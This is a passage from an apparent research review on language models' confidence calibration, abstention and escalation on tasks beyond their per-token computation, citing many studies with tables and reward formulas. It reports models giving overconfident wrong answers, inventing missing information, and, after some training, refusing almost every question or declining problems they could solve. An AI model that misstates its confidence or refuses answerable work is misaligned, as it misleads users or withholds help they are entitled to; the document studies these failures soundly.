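The timing determines what the model has to go on. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper about training reasoning models to state their confidence, points out that confidence before the reasoning and confidence after the answer rest on different information. The same notation extends to the check in a new conversation:

- before the attempt: P(correct | question)
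- after the answer: P(correct | question, working, answer)
- in a new conversation: P(correct | question, answer)

Suppose a model answers a certain multiplication problem correctly in one attempt out of five. Before an attempt, its confidence that it will be correct should be 20%. Once it has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so a perfect judge would give it a 0% or 100% chance of being correct.

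Predicting before an attempt whether a model will multiply two numbers correctly can be easy, because the question shows how many digits they have. Judging a finished answer is often much harder. To say in one word whether 30,218,783 is the product of 4,837 and 6,259, a model has to work out the middle digits in a single forward pass, so the check can also require more computation than the pass allows. Rounding or looking at the last digit would not reveal that this answer is wrong.

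Checking is easier when the answer includes a claim that the model can test separately. Testing whether 13 divides 9677 takes much less work than deciding whether 9677 is prime, which helps explain why GPT-4 could reject so many of its own false claims in the snowballing experiment. A product given without working includes no such claim. The model could check it by writing out the multiplication in the new conversation, but the user could have asked for that working in the first place.

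### What GPT-3 learned to say about arithmetic

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is one of the earliest studies of stated confidence, and its tasks are among the closest to problems that exceed a model's per-token computation. The study trained GPT-3 to follow each direct answer with a confidence figure such as "61%". It used 21 kinds of arithmetic question, most of them divided into levels by the number of digits and how the numbers were written.

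The training label for each question was the share of questions at the same level that GPT-3 got right, which was treated as the correct confidence. The model was trained on about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction. It was then tested on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208.

The table gives the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), multiplied by 100, so lower numbers are better.

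| Source of the confidence figure | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's statement | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Probability GPT-3 gave its answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| The same figure every time | 34.1 | 15.3 |

GPT-3's stated confidence was clearly the best guide to its accuracy on questions with several right answers. On multiplication and division, it was no better than giving the same confidence figure for every question, and the model's own probabilities were a better guide than either.

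Lin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 had learned only that large numbers are hard. They compared it with a simple predictor based on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 scored 12.7 and the predictor scored 17.7, where lower is better. On questions with several right answers, GPT-3 scored 29.0 and the predictor 29.7. GPT-3's scores in this comparison differ somewhat from those above. GPT-3 probably used more than the size of the numbers, but the evidence comes mainly from the multiplication and division questions.

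The labels also limited what GPT-3 could learn. As Lin and colleagues note, 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low confidence label because GPT-3 did poorly on most two-digit products. The training taught the model how likely it was to get a type of question wrong, not whether a particular answer was right. Even that would be a useful warning on tasks that exceed the model's per-token computation.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers asked models for the probability that an answer they had proposed was true. The models' judgements improved when they could first see several of their own sampled answers. The researchers also trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, without proposing one. This predicted probability rose when the prompt included a hint towards solving a maths word problem. The predictions carried over partly to new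 tasks but were less well calibrated there.

Without special training, the chatbots of the time did worse. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models were overconfident when simply asked to state their confidence as a number, and that this number was a poor predictor of which answers were wrong. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that asking for a chain of thought did not improve the calibration of stated confidence.

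### Confidence that moves too little

Newer models still tend to overstate their confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

The average hides errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. They got 58.6% of the logic problems right, and this was the hardest set on which they could in principle have scored 100%.

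LifeEval varies the difficulty of a question without changing the kind of question. It gives a model a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but by less than the actual probability did. With the one-year range, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%.

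| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that the guess was in range (%) | 54.2 | 52.8 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 53.5 | 66.5 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty (slope) | 0.168 | 0.732 |

A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy when questions get harder. For a model that guesses well, a slope of 1 means its confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older small model, had a slope of 0.996. The reasoning models guessed ages only slightly better than the others, so their advantage was mostly in judging how likely their guesses were to be right.

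LifeEval is an imperfect stand-in for a task that exceeds a model's per-token computation, because it varies how uncertain the facts are, not how much computation the answer needs. No calculation can reveal when a particular person will die, whereas multiplying two long numbers has one certain answer and the only uncertainty is whether the model can find it. The training text also contains a lot about lifespans but much less about how many digits a language model can multiply.

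### Predictions before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Every model was overconfident. Most gave higher estimates, on average, for the tasks they could solve than for those they couldn't, but newer and larger models were not generally better at distinguishing the two. Only the Claude models seemed to improve at this from one version to the next.

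The researchers had to turn off hidden reasoning for this test, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the whole task first and judged its finished answer instead of predicting whether it would succeed. This matters for over-budget tasks too, because a model that works through a long multiplication before saying whether it can do it has already done the computation that the prediction was meant to avoid.

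In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers, one at a time. It could decline an offer or attempt a programming task, gaining $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. The researchers chose tasks that each model had a 50% chance of solving, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. Even after seeing their earlier failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

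In a third experiment, the models worked on longer software tasks with up to 70 tool calls and gave a new estimate after each call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Some increase in confidence is reasonable, since a model that has done most of a task correctly has fewer steps left to get wrong. But the Sonnet models also slowly gained confidence on tasks they ultimately failed.

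*Blind Spots* (2026) also found that models lower their predictions of success too little when tasks get harder. It asked models to predict their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, these overestimates grew to 15 and 41 points, even though all the models lowered their predictions.

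### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

Michael and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning models judge their answers better. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reaches the same conclusion across several datasets and model families, and attributes this to the way these models adjust their confidence as they reason. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how much trouble a model had with a question.

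In the software experiment, reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their own success, and sometimes worse. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every reasoning setting, more reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. Between the lowest and highest settings, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

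These findings are compatible because reasoning can help a model tell easy questions from hard ones and still increase its confidence in a mistake it never corrects.

### Confidence and the length of a calculation

A direct test would plot stated confidence and actual accuracy against the number of digits in a product, hops in a question or steps in a chain. Few published studies seem to do this. Lin and colleagues came close by grouping arithmetic questions by digit count, but they studied GPT-3 after training it to state its confidence, so their results are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would answer.

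*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a suitable prompt, used with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models. The prompt tells the model not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about the complexity of the reasoning, the number of steps and the ways it might fail, and then give a percentage.

Whoever runs the test would also have to tell the model whether it can write out its working before answering. GPT-5, for example, was far more accurate on long products when it could reason at length, so the honest answer to "Can you multiply these numbers?" depends on whether it can do so. A model could estimate its accuracy with written working well and still be badly overconfident about answering directly.

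A model might also overestimate itself because it knows the method. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals but still claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. It got the same comparison right when it used those numbers as a teaching example. Even a two-layer transformer can learn to multiply four-digit numbers, so Zhang goes too far in arguing that the transformer's design makes reliable execution impossible. But the gap between explaining a method and carrying it out is real, and it also appeared in Tower of Hanoi.

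If a model's self-assessment is based on whether it knows the method, it would be most misleading on tasks that exceed the model's per-token computation, because the model often does know the method for them. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) offers some indirect support. Models were given a description of a prediction task and asked to rate their own skill at it, and the ratings were a comparatively unreliable guide to how well they did.

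### Warnings that nobody asked for

Researchers in all these studies asked for a confidence figure. Ordinary users seldom do, so they will usually see a warning only if the model gives one unprompted. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that models rarely express confidence unless explicitly prompted to.

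It is much less clear how often models give unprompted warnings on tasks that exceed their per-token computation, because most experiments on such tasks allow only a bare answer. One exception is the snowballing study, in which models could hedge but seldom did. It dates from 2023, so its findings may not hold for current models.

Calibration studies can also discard replies in which a model expresses doubt in words. Michael and colleagues removed 54 replies containing phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them, though they found these cases promising. With 11 models and about 7,500 questions each, that is fewer than one reply in a thousand. But the prompts required a numerical confidence in a fixed format, so they did little to elicit warnings in words.

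### Whether models know more than they state

Probes can often predict a failure that the model doesn't mention, and some researchers conclude that models know their limits but don't state them.

With just 50 examples in the prompt and no further training, GPT-3's stated confidence was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues argue that 50 examples are too few to teach a model new features that work across so many kinds of question, so GPT-3 probably already had useful information about its own errors.

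*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that models represent calibration and stated confidence along perpendicular directions in their activations, which would mean that one can change without the other.

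In the job-offer experiment, however, Barkan and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence strongly predicted which offers they accepted, and that their decisions were roughly rational if that confidence was accurate. A model with a more accurate private estimate could have used it to earn more money. The overconfidence therefore seems to affect what these models do as well as what they write.

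Saxena and Upadhyay (2026, *Nudgeability*) tested whether models respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Nine open models answered questions, most of which required combining several facts, and could call a search tool if needed. Near the end of each model's reasoning, the researchers inserted "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" and let the model continue.

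Models called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. A model with good access to its own limits should mostly have switched to calling the tool for questions it couldn't answer and to answering the ones it could. Only 42% of the changes were of this kind, 2 percentage points more than random changes would have produced. Saxena and Upadhyay did not measure the models' internal signals, and a first-person sentence may have overridden those signals. The result still suggests that adding words of doubt to the reasoning does little to help a model find the questions it will fail.

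Whether models "know" their limits depends on what "know" means. Their activations and token probabilities often contain information that predicts failure. There is much less evidence that models use this information to form a judgement such as "I will probably get this wrong" and then withhold it. The information may instead have little influence on their words or decisions.

### How readers respond to confident wording

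To measure how much people trust confident wording, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all bilingual in English. The participants saw hard geography questions with the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer. They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

Participants relied on strongly worded replies 65.42% of the time, averaged over the four languages. The researchers separately prompted models to answer exam questions with expressions of certainty or doubt and measured how often the strongly worded answers were wrong. They multiplied the two rates to estimate how often a reader would rely on a wrong answer when the wording was strong.

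| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording (%) | 66.34 | 54.54 | 61.90 | 78.91 |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong (%) | 11.26 | 15.97 | 15.42 | 14.85 |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers (%) | 7.47 | 8.71 | 9.55 | 11.72 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, which was wrong far more often, the estimate ranged from 25.20% in English to 54.95% in Japanese. Multiplying the rates assumes that people who have seen the answers would rely on wrong ones as often as right ones. The two rates also come from different questions, so the products are only rough estimates.

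Readers relied even more on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", than on strongly worded ones. A bare product like 30,218,783 is also a plain reply, so a model can mislead someone without claiming certainty. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites related work by Steyvers and colleagues, who found a persistent gap between the confidence that a model's ordinary explanations convey to users and the model's internal probabilities.

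Hedging reduces reliance, but its effect depends on the language. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, perhaps because hedges are so common in everyday Japanese.

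## Training and prompting models to abstain

Readers rely on a wrong answer with no stated confidence about as readily as on a confident one, so a model could protect them by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. Abstaining more often also withholds some right answers, so the benefit depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### When an answer is worth giving

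Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that any test could announce in its instructions. The test sets a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and otherwise decline.

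With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) In tests by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-4 got 60% of products of two three-digit numbers right. At that accuracy, answering such a question scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. With t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and answering scores 0.2 on average. With t = 0, there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading, which rewards guessing.

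The rule can also be used in reverse to choose a threshold. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be c/(1 + c). For example, if someone thinks a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, they should want an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the confidence threshold t. If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a small penalty will favor models that answer readily and a large one will favor models that abstain readily. When the prompt includes t, a model can adjust how readily it answers.

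### Coverage and error

A model that declines every question makes no errors, so an error rate means little without coverage, the share of questions the model answers. GPT-4's results on 400 products, 100 of each size from two to five digits, show how error rate and coverage change together. The table gives the total scores for three simple rules applied to those results, under each of three thresholds.

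| Rule | Coverage (%) | Wrong among answers (%) | Score, t = 0 | Score, t = 0.5 | Score, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 59.3 | 163 | −74 | −548 |
| Decline at four or more digits | 50 | 21.5 | 157 | 114 | 28 |
| Decline at three or more digits | 25 | 3.0 | 97 | 94 | 88 |

A different rule scores best at each threshold. Accuracy over all 400 questions would favour answering every question, and the error rate alone would favour the most cautious rule.

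Kalai and colleagues suggest checking a model by comparing its accuracy and error rate at several thresholds. If it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%, fewer than a quarter of its answers should be wrong. The middle rule passes this check because the easy two-digit products bring its overall error rate down to 21.5%, but it still loses points on three-digit products. A report should therefore also give coverage and error rate for each level of difficulty.

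### Questions that have no answer

Most research on abstention studies questions that nobody could answer from the information given. In one example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight, so even a more powerful model could not work out the dose.

A question can have an answer and still exceed a model's per-token computation. Whether a model should decline to multiply 4,837 by 6,259, for example, depends on which model it is and whether it can write out its working, so researchers have to test the particular model to label the question. Unanswerable questions don't require this testing, because researchers can create them by deleting a necessary number from an ordinary problem, and the label is then correct for every model.

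AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions lack necessary details, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. No category covers questions that need more computation than a model can perform per token.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often models abstained when they should have, counting hedges and caveats as abstention. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. The study also included two models with extra training in reasoning, a DeepSeek-R1 model built from Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1, built from Qwen 2.5 32B. They did 24% worse on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science questions.

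Giving s1.1 more reasoning tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed about the same or got worse, depending on the dataset. The reasoning often expressed uncertainty, yet the final answer was definite. Sometimes the model invented the missing information. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different reasoning settings were mixed.

The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model, at successive stages of its training. Abstention fell after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever outputs earn a high reward. This stage rewarded verifiably correct answers, so it did not teach the model when to decline.

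The 24% figure rests on only two pairs of models, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes, but later evidence from more models points the same way. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. Across the families, the reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, while the opposite was true of the ordinary versions. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning afterward.

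This weakness seems to come from how developers train reasoning, because changing the reward reduced it. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised models for continuing to reason after they had decided whether information was missing. In four small models, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models could still answer ordinary questions.

Prompting can also help. When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing when to abstain, both reasoning and non-reasoning models abstained more often without declining many more answerable questions.

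### Stopping before a failed attempt

The same kind of prompt had almost no effect on questions that were answerable but too hard. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang and colleagues told four reasoning models that some maths problems might be beyond them, and that they should admit this and outline an approach. The models still did not decline any of the contest problems they failed. The test used one prompt and one kind of task, but it suggests that results on unanswerable questions may not apply to questions that exceed a model's per-token computation.

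Zhang and colleagues define a model's "operational capability boundary" as the line between the questions it solves and those it fails under fixed test conditions. The boundary can therefore move if the conditions change, such as when the model gets more tokens. This definition resembles that of an over-budget task, but it covers failures of every kind.

They built two monitors to predict which side of the boundary a question is on. The first applies their classifiers to the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it starts reasoning. These classifiers were nearly perfect on a small set of contest problems.

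The second monitor counts phrases in the reasoning. "No mistake" and "I'm confident" count as confident, and "wait" and "not sure" count as uncertain. The monitor divides the reasoning into stages and stops the model if uncertain phrases have outnumbered confident ones in too many stages. For GPT-OSS-20B, this signal was useful after only 2% of the reasoning.

When the hidden-state monitor predicts failure, it makes the model begin its reply by saying that the question is beyond its capabilities. The phrase monitor interrupts the reasoning and sends a new prompt with a similar message. In both cases, the model then outlines a possible approach. The monitor determines when the model declines, so the method doesn't show that the model has learned to judge its own limits.

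The table gives results for the hidden-state monitor with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy before and after (%) | Failures it stopped (%) | Successes it stopped (%) | Tokens saved on failures (%) | Tokens saved on all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.6 → 73.7 | 98.9 | 1.2 | 17.4 | 5.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 76.9 → 73.8 | 97.9 | 4.0 | 69.7 | 16.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 56.2 → 55.3 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 86.2 | 42.4 |
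| QwQ-32B | 71.5 → 71.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 | 27.9 |

The paper's headline saving of 62.7% to 93.6% is for the better monitor for each model, counting only the questions that the model got wrong. Over all questions, the better monitor saved 16.4% to 42.4%. The hidden-state monitor saved little with GPT-OSS-20B because the model sometimes rejected the inserted statement and started reasoning again.

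The phrase monitor stopped every failure in three of the models without reducing accuracy. In R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, it stopped 63.3% of failures and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The near-perfect results in the three models are hard to reconcile with the paper's report that phrase counts separate solved from unsolved questions with about 85% accuracy on average.

At the 4,096-token limit, nearly all the failed attempts had run out of tokens, so the monitors mostly replaced unfinished replies with an admission of failure. This saves time but prevents few confident wrong answers. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit to each model's maximum, every attempt finished, and the monitors still reduced the tokens used on failures by 36.5% to 94.6%.

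Asking the model to check its own answer worked much worse. GPT-OSS-20B rejected 46% of its wrong answers but also 57% of its right ones.

The outlines may be useful in themselves. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, rated them much less misleading than the original replies for all four models, more helpful for three, and slightly less helpful for GPT-OSS-20B.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

Developers can also train the model to decline to answer. In one method, R-Tuning, they first ask the model a set of training questions and record which ones it gets wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes each training example as containing the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Software can treat "I am unsure" as a refusal.

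This method suits tasks that exceed a model's per-token computation because the labels come from the model's own failures. A developer could collect them for multiplication problems with different numbers of digits, with and without written intermediate steps.

Training on refusals usually increases abstention, but often at a high cost in coverage. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Trust-Align, a method for training such models to abstain, had these effects on two Qwen2.5 models:

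| | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstentions (%) | 35.7 | 89.3 | 57.0 | 89.7 |
| Answer accuracy (%) | 49.1 | 22.7 | 57.9 | 24.5 |

After training, the models attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* concludes that the training moved the models along the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving it. A developer could get a similar effect by raising the confidence threshold for answering in a model that already states its confidence.

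*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) measures how many correct answers are lost when a model is adapted to abstain. It uses a small Qwen model that reads images to compare ordinary fine-tuning on refusals with ReFrain, a method that uses a probe to decide when to abstain. The last column shows how many of 5,626 standard questions the original model got right but the new system did not.

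| Method | Correct abstentions (%) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| ReFrain, strictest setting | 61.9 | 0 |
| ReFrain, looser setting | 74.1 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 87.5 | 140 |
| The same probe at its default threshold | 92.2 | 298 |

The starting model abstained correctly 54.6% of the time. Fine-tuning also corrected 33 wrong answers, which ReFrain cannot do because it only withholds answers.

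### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can instead learn to give an answer with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right, and leave the choice of threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

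reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a penalty for the distance between the confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while a wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

A model gets the highest average score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60%, the model scores 0.36 on average by stating a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.2 by stating a confidence of 1. A model that states the true probability p scores p² on average. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

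Some other penalties lack this second property. With the logarithmic penalty common in machine learning, a model that gives an answer with a 20% chance of being right, and honestly states 20% confidence, would earn about −0.3 on average. It could earn 0 instead by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, removing the relevant paragraphs from some of them. They compared RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

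| | Ordinary training | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC of stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets: accuracy (%) | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Six other datasets: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Models trained on maths problems instead had a calibration error of 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with ordinary training. These problems have answers, so they are closer to over-budget tasks than the questions with missing paragraphs are.

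Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a confidence threshold will work well. A model that gave every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 62% would be perfectly calibrated if 62% of its answers were right, but a threshold would then accept all of them or none. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 means its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but with many mistakes.

Damani and colleagues point out that a model with limited computation can be uncertain even about a question whose answer is fixed. RLCR should therefore apply in principle to a long product. But the models in their experiments stated their confidence after reasoning, so the results don't show whether the method works when a model answers directly.

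Rewarding calibration can also make a model abstain on almost every question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B on answerable maths problems with several rewards. The original model abstained on 3.1% of questions. After training with a logarithmic reward it abstained on 99.9%, and with a Brier reward on 98.8%, including nearly all the easy questions. A third reward reduced abstention to 0.6%. If a reward depends too much on calibration, a model can score well by giving no answer and stating no confidence, which may have happened here.

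### Rewarding "I don't know"

The third approach gives abstention its own reward. *TruthRL* (2025) assigns +1 to a right answer, 0 to abstaining and −1 to a wrong answer. Training samples several replies to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If abstaining and a wrong answer both scored −1, training could not favour one over the other. With that two-outcome reward, abstention quickly fell to almost zero, but with the three-outcome reward the model kept abstaining on some questions.

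*TruthRL*'s reward matches the rule from Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) criticises this fixed threshold and proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on how often the model's other attempts at the question succeed. This reward is +1 if the other attempts all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed.

A developer could also change the threshold by choosing a different fixed reward, a, for abstaining. If wrong answers still score −1, answering has the higher expected score when p is greater than (1 + a)/2, so a reward of 0.5 sets the threshold at 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) leaves this reward adjustable and applies it to answerable questions from medical exams and maths competitions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets the model abstain at any token of its reasoning, so it can stop once an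 attempt looks unpromising.

Training with three outcomes can collapse. Early on, a model may get most questions wrong, so abstaining usually scores better than answering. *KARL* (2026) reports that the model may then start to abstain in every sampled reply. Because all the replies earn the same reward, none scores above or below the average, and learning stops before the model has found out which questions it could solve. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and proposes a fix similar to RLCR, in which correctness must count for more than calibration.

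*Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model a reward of 0.3 for writing "I don't know" in response to an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the missing information. In *DeclineCraft*'s tests, the Abstain-R1 model abstained correctly 87.7% of the time and attempted 73.1% of answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly just as often but attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones.

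When a model refuses a question that needs more computation than it can do per token, it would explain that it needs to write out its working or use a calculator. If it can do either, it should usually do so instead of refusing.

### Refusals that go out of date

Refusals that suit one model can be wrong for its successor. It would have been reasonable to train GPT-5.2 to decline four-digit multiplication problems when it had to answer directly. But GPT-5.5 gets nearly all such problems right, so if OpenAI had reused those refusals to train it, it would mostly have been trained to decline problems it could answer correctly.

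Labels can go out of date during training. R-Tuning labels a training example "unsure" if the starting model got the question wrong, but the example also contains the correct answer. The model may learn that answer and still learn to label it "unsure".

In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for information, a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns 1 − p, where p is the chance that an earlier version of the model would succeed. If the earlier version succeeded 20% of the time, declining earns 0.8. A model that has since improved to 70% would still do better by declining, because answering earns 0.7 on average. The method partly corrects for this by lowering the reward for declining when the model declines too often across a batch of questions.

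RLCR avoids fixed labels by basing each reward on the answer the model has just given, so the model's stated confidence has to rise as the model improves. After training, however, the model can gain a calculator or a larger token limit while its learned estimate of its chances of answering correctly stays the same.

### Refusals triggered by wording

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to abstain based on how a question is worded. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about scenes and abstain when the scene didn't provide the answer. The models gave identical answers to the same question in different scenes. A simple classifier that saw only the question's words performed as well as the models, and words such as "who" and "design" had an outsized influence on the decision to abstain.

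The wording of a multiplication problem contains useful information, but a model that learned only to decline problems with long numbers would also refuse easy products such as 500,000,000 × 200,000,000. Researchers could test for this by pairing problems that look alike but differ in difficulty, such as long sums with and without difficult carries, and reporting coverage and error separately for the easy and hard versions.

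## Routing hard problems to more computation

When a question is too hard to answer directly, a model can avoid a confident wrong answer by refusing or by escalating, which means using more computation on the question. It can escalate by writing out its reasoning, using a tool such as a calculator or a Python program, or passing the question to a larger model.

### What each kind of extra computation fixes

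Written reasoning works best when the model can do every step and write down each result, as in long multiplication and two-hop questions. It helps much less with counting identical letters, and it is unreliable when the chain is so long that a mistake becomes likely, unless the model detects its mistakes.

A tool suits tasks that have an exact procedure. A short program can add two 100-digit numbers, count 600 letters or list the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, and the number of dependent steps hardly matters. But a calculator can't name the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*, and a program gives a useless result if the model sets up the wrong calculation.

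A larger model helps most when the smaller one lacks a fact or a method and would fail no matter how much it wrote. Its advantage on direct answers is less predictable, as the two-hop results for Llama 3 showed. A larger model that can multiply longer numbers without writing out the steps will still fail once the numbers are long enough.

### When escalation is worth its cost

Suppose a direct answer costs 1 unit, escalation costs 20 units and gives the right answer 98% of the time, and a wrong answer does 100 units of harm. These costs are invented. If the model has a probability p of being right when it answers directly, the expected costs are

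direct answer: 1 + 100(1 − p)

escalation: 20 + 100 × 0.02 = 22

Answering directly is cheaper only if p is greater than 0.79. In general, the threshold is

q − (E − D)/L

where q is the chance that escalation succeeds, E and D are the costs of escalating and of answering directly, and L is the harm from a wrong answer.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a wrong answer does. If the harm is only 20 units, the threshold falls to 3%, and the model should answer nearly every question directly. If the harm is 1,000, the threshold is about 96%. Tools with a small penalty for use also raise the threshold. With the original harm of 100, a calculator that carries a penalty of 2 units and gives the right result 99.9% of the time is worth using unless the model is at least 98.9% likely to be right without it.

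Even with the right threshold, a model that overestimates its chance of being right can answer directly when it should use more computation. If its chance is 70% but it estimates 85%, it will answer directly, with an expected loss of 31 instead of 22.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 tasks exceed the model's per-token computation. For simplicity, the model always fails these when it answers directly and always gets the other 700 right. A detector flags 80% of the 300 hard tasks and mistakenly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore correctly sends 240 tasks for more computation and needlessly sends 70. It misses the other 60 hard tasks, which become confident wrong answers.

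| Policy | Tasks escalated | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 300 | 31,000 |
| Always escalate | 1,000 | 20 | 22,000 |
| Use the detector | 310 | 66 | 13,510 |
| Use a perfect detector | 300 | 6 | 7,300 |

The wrong answers include the 2% of escalated tasks that still fail. Using the detector takes much less computation than escalating every task, but it results in more than three times as many wrong answers.

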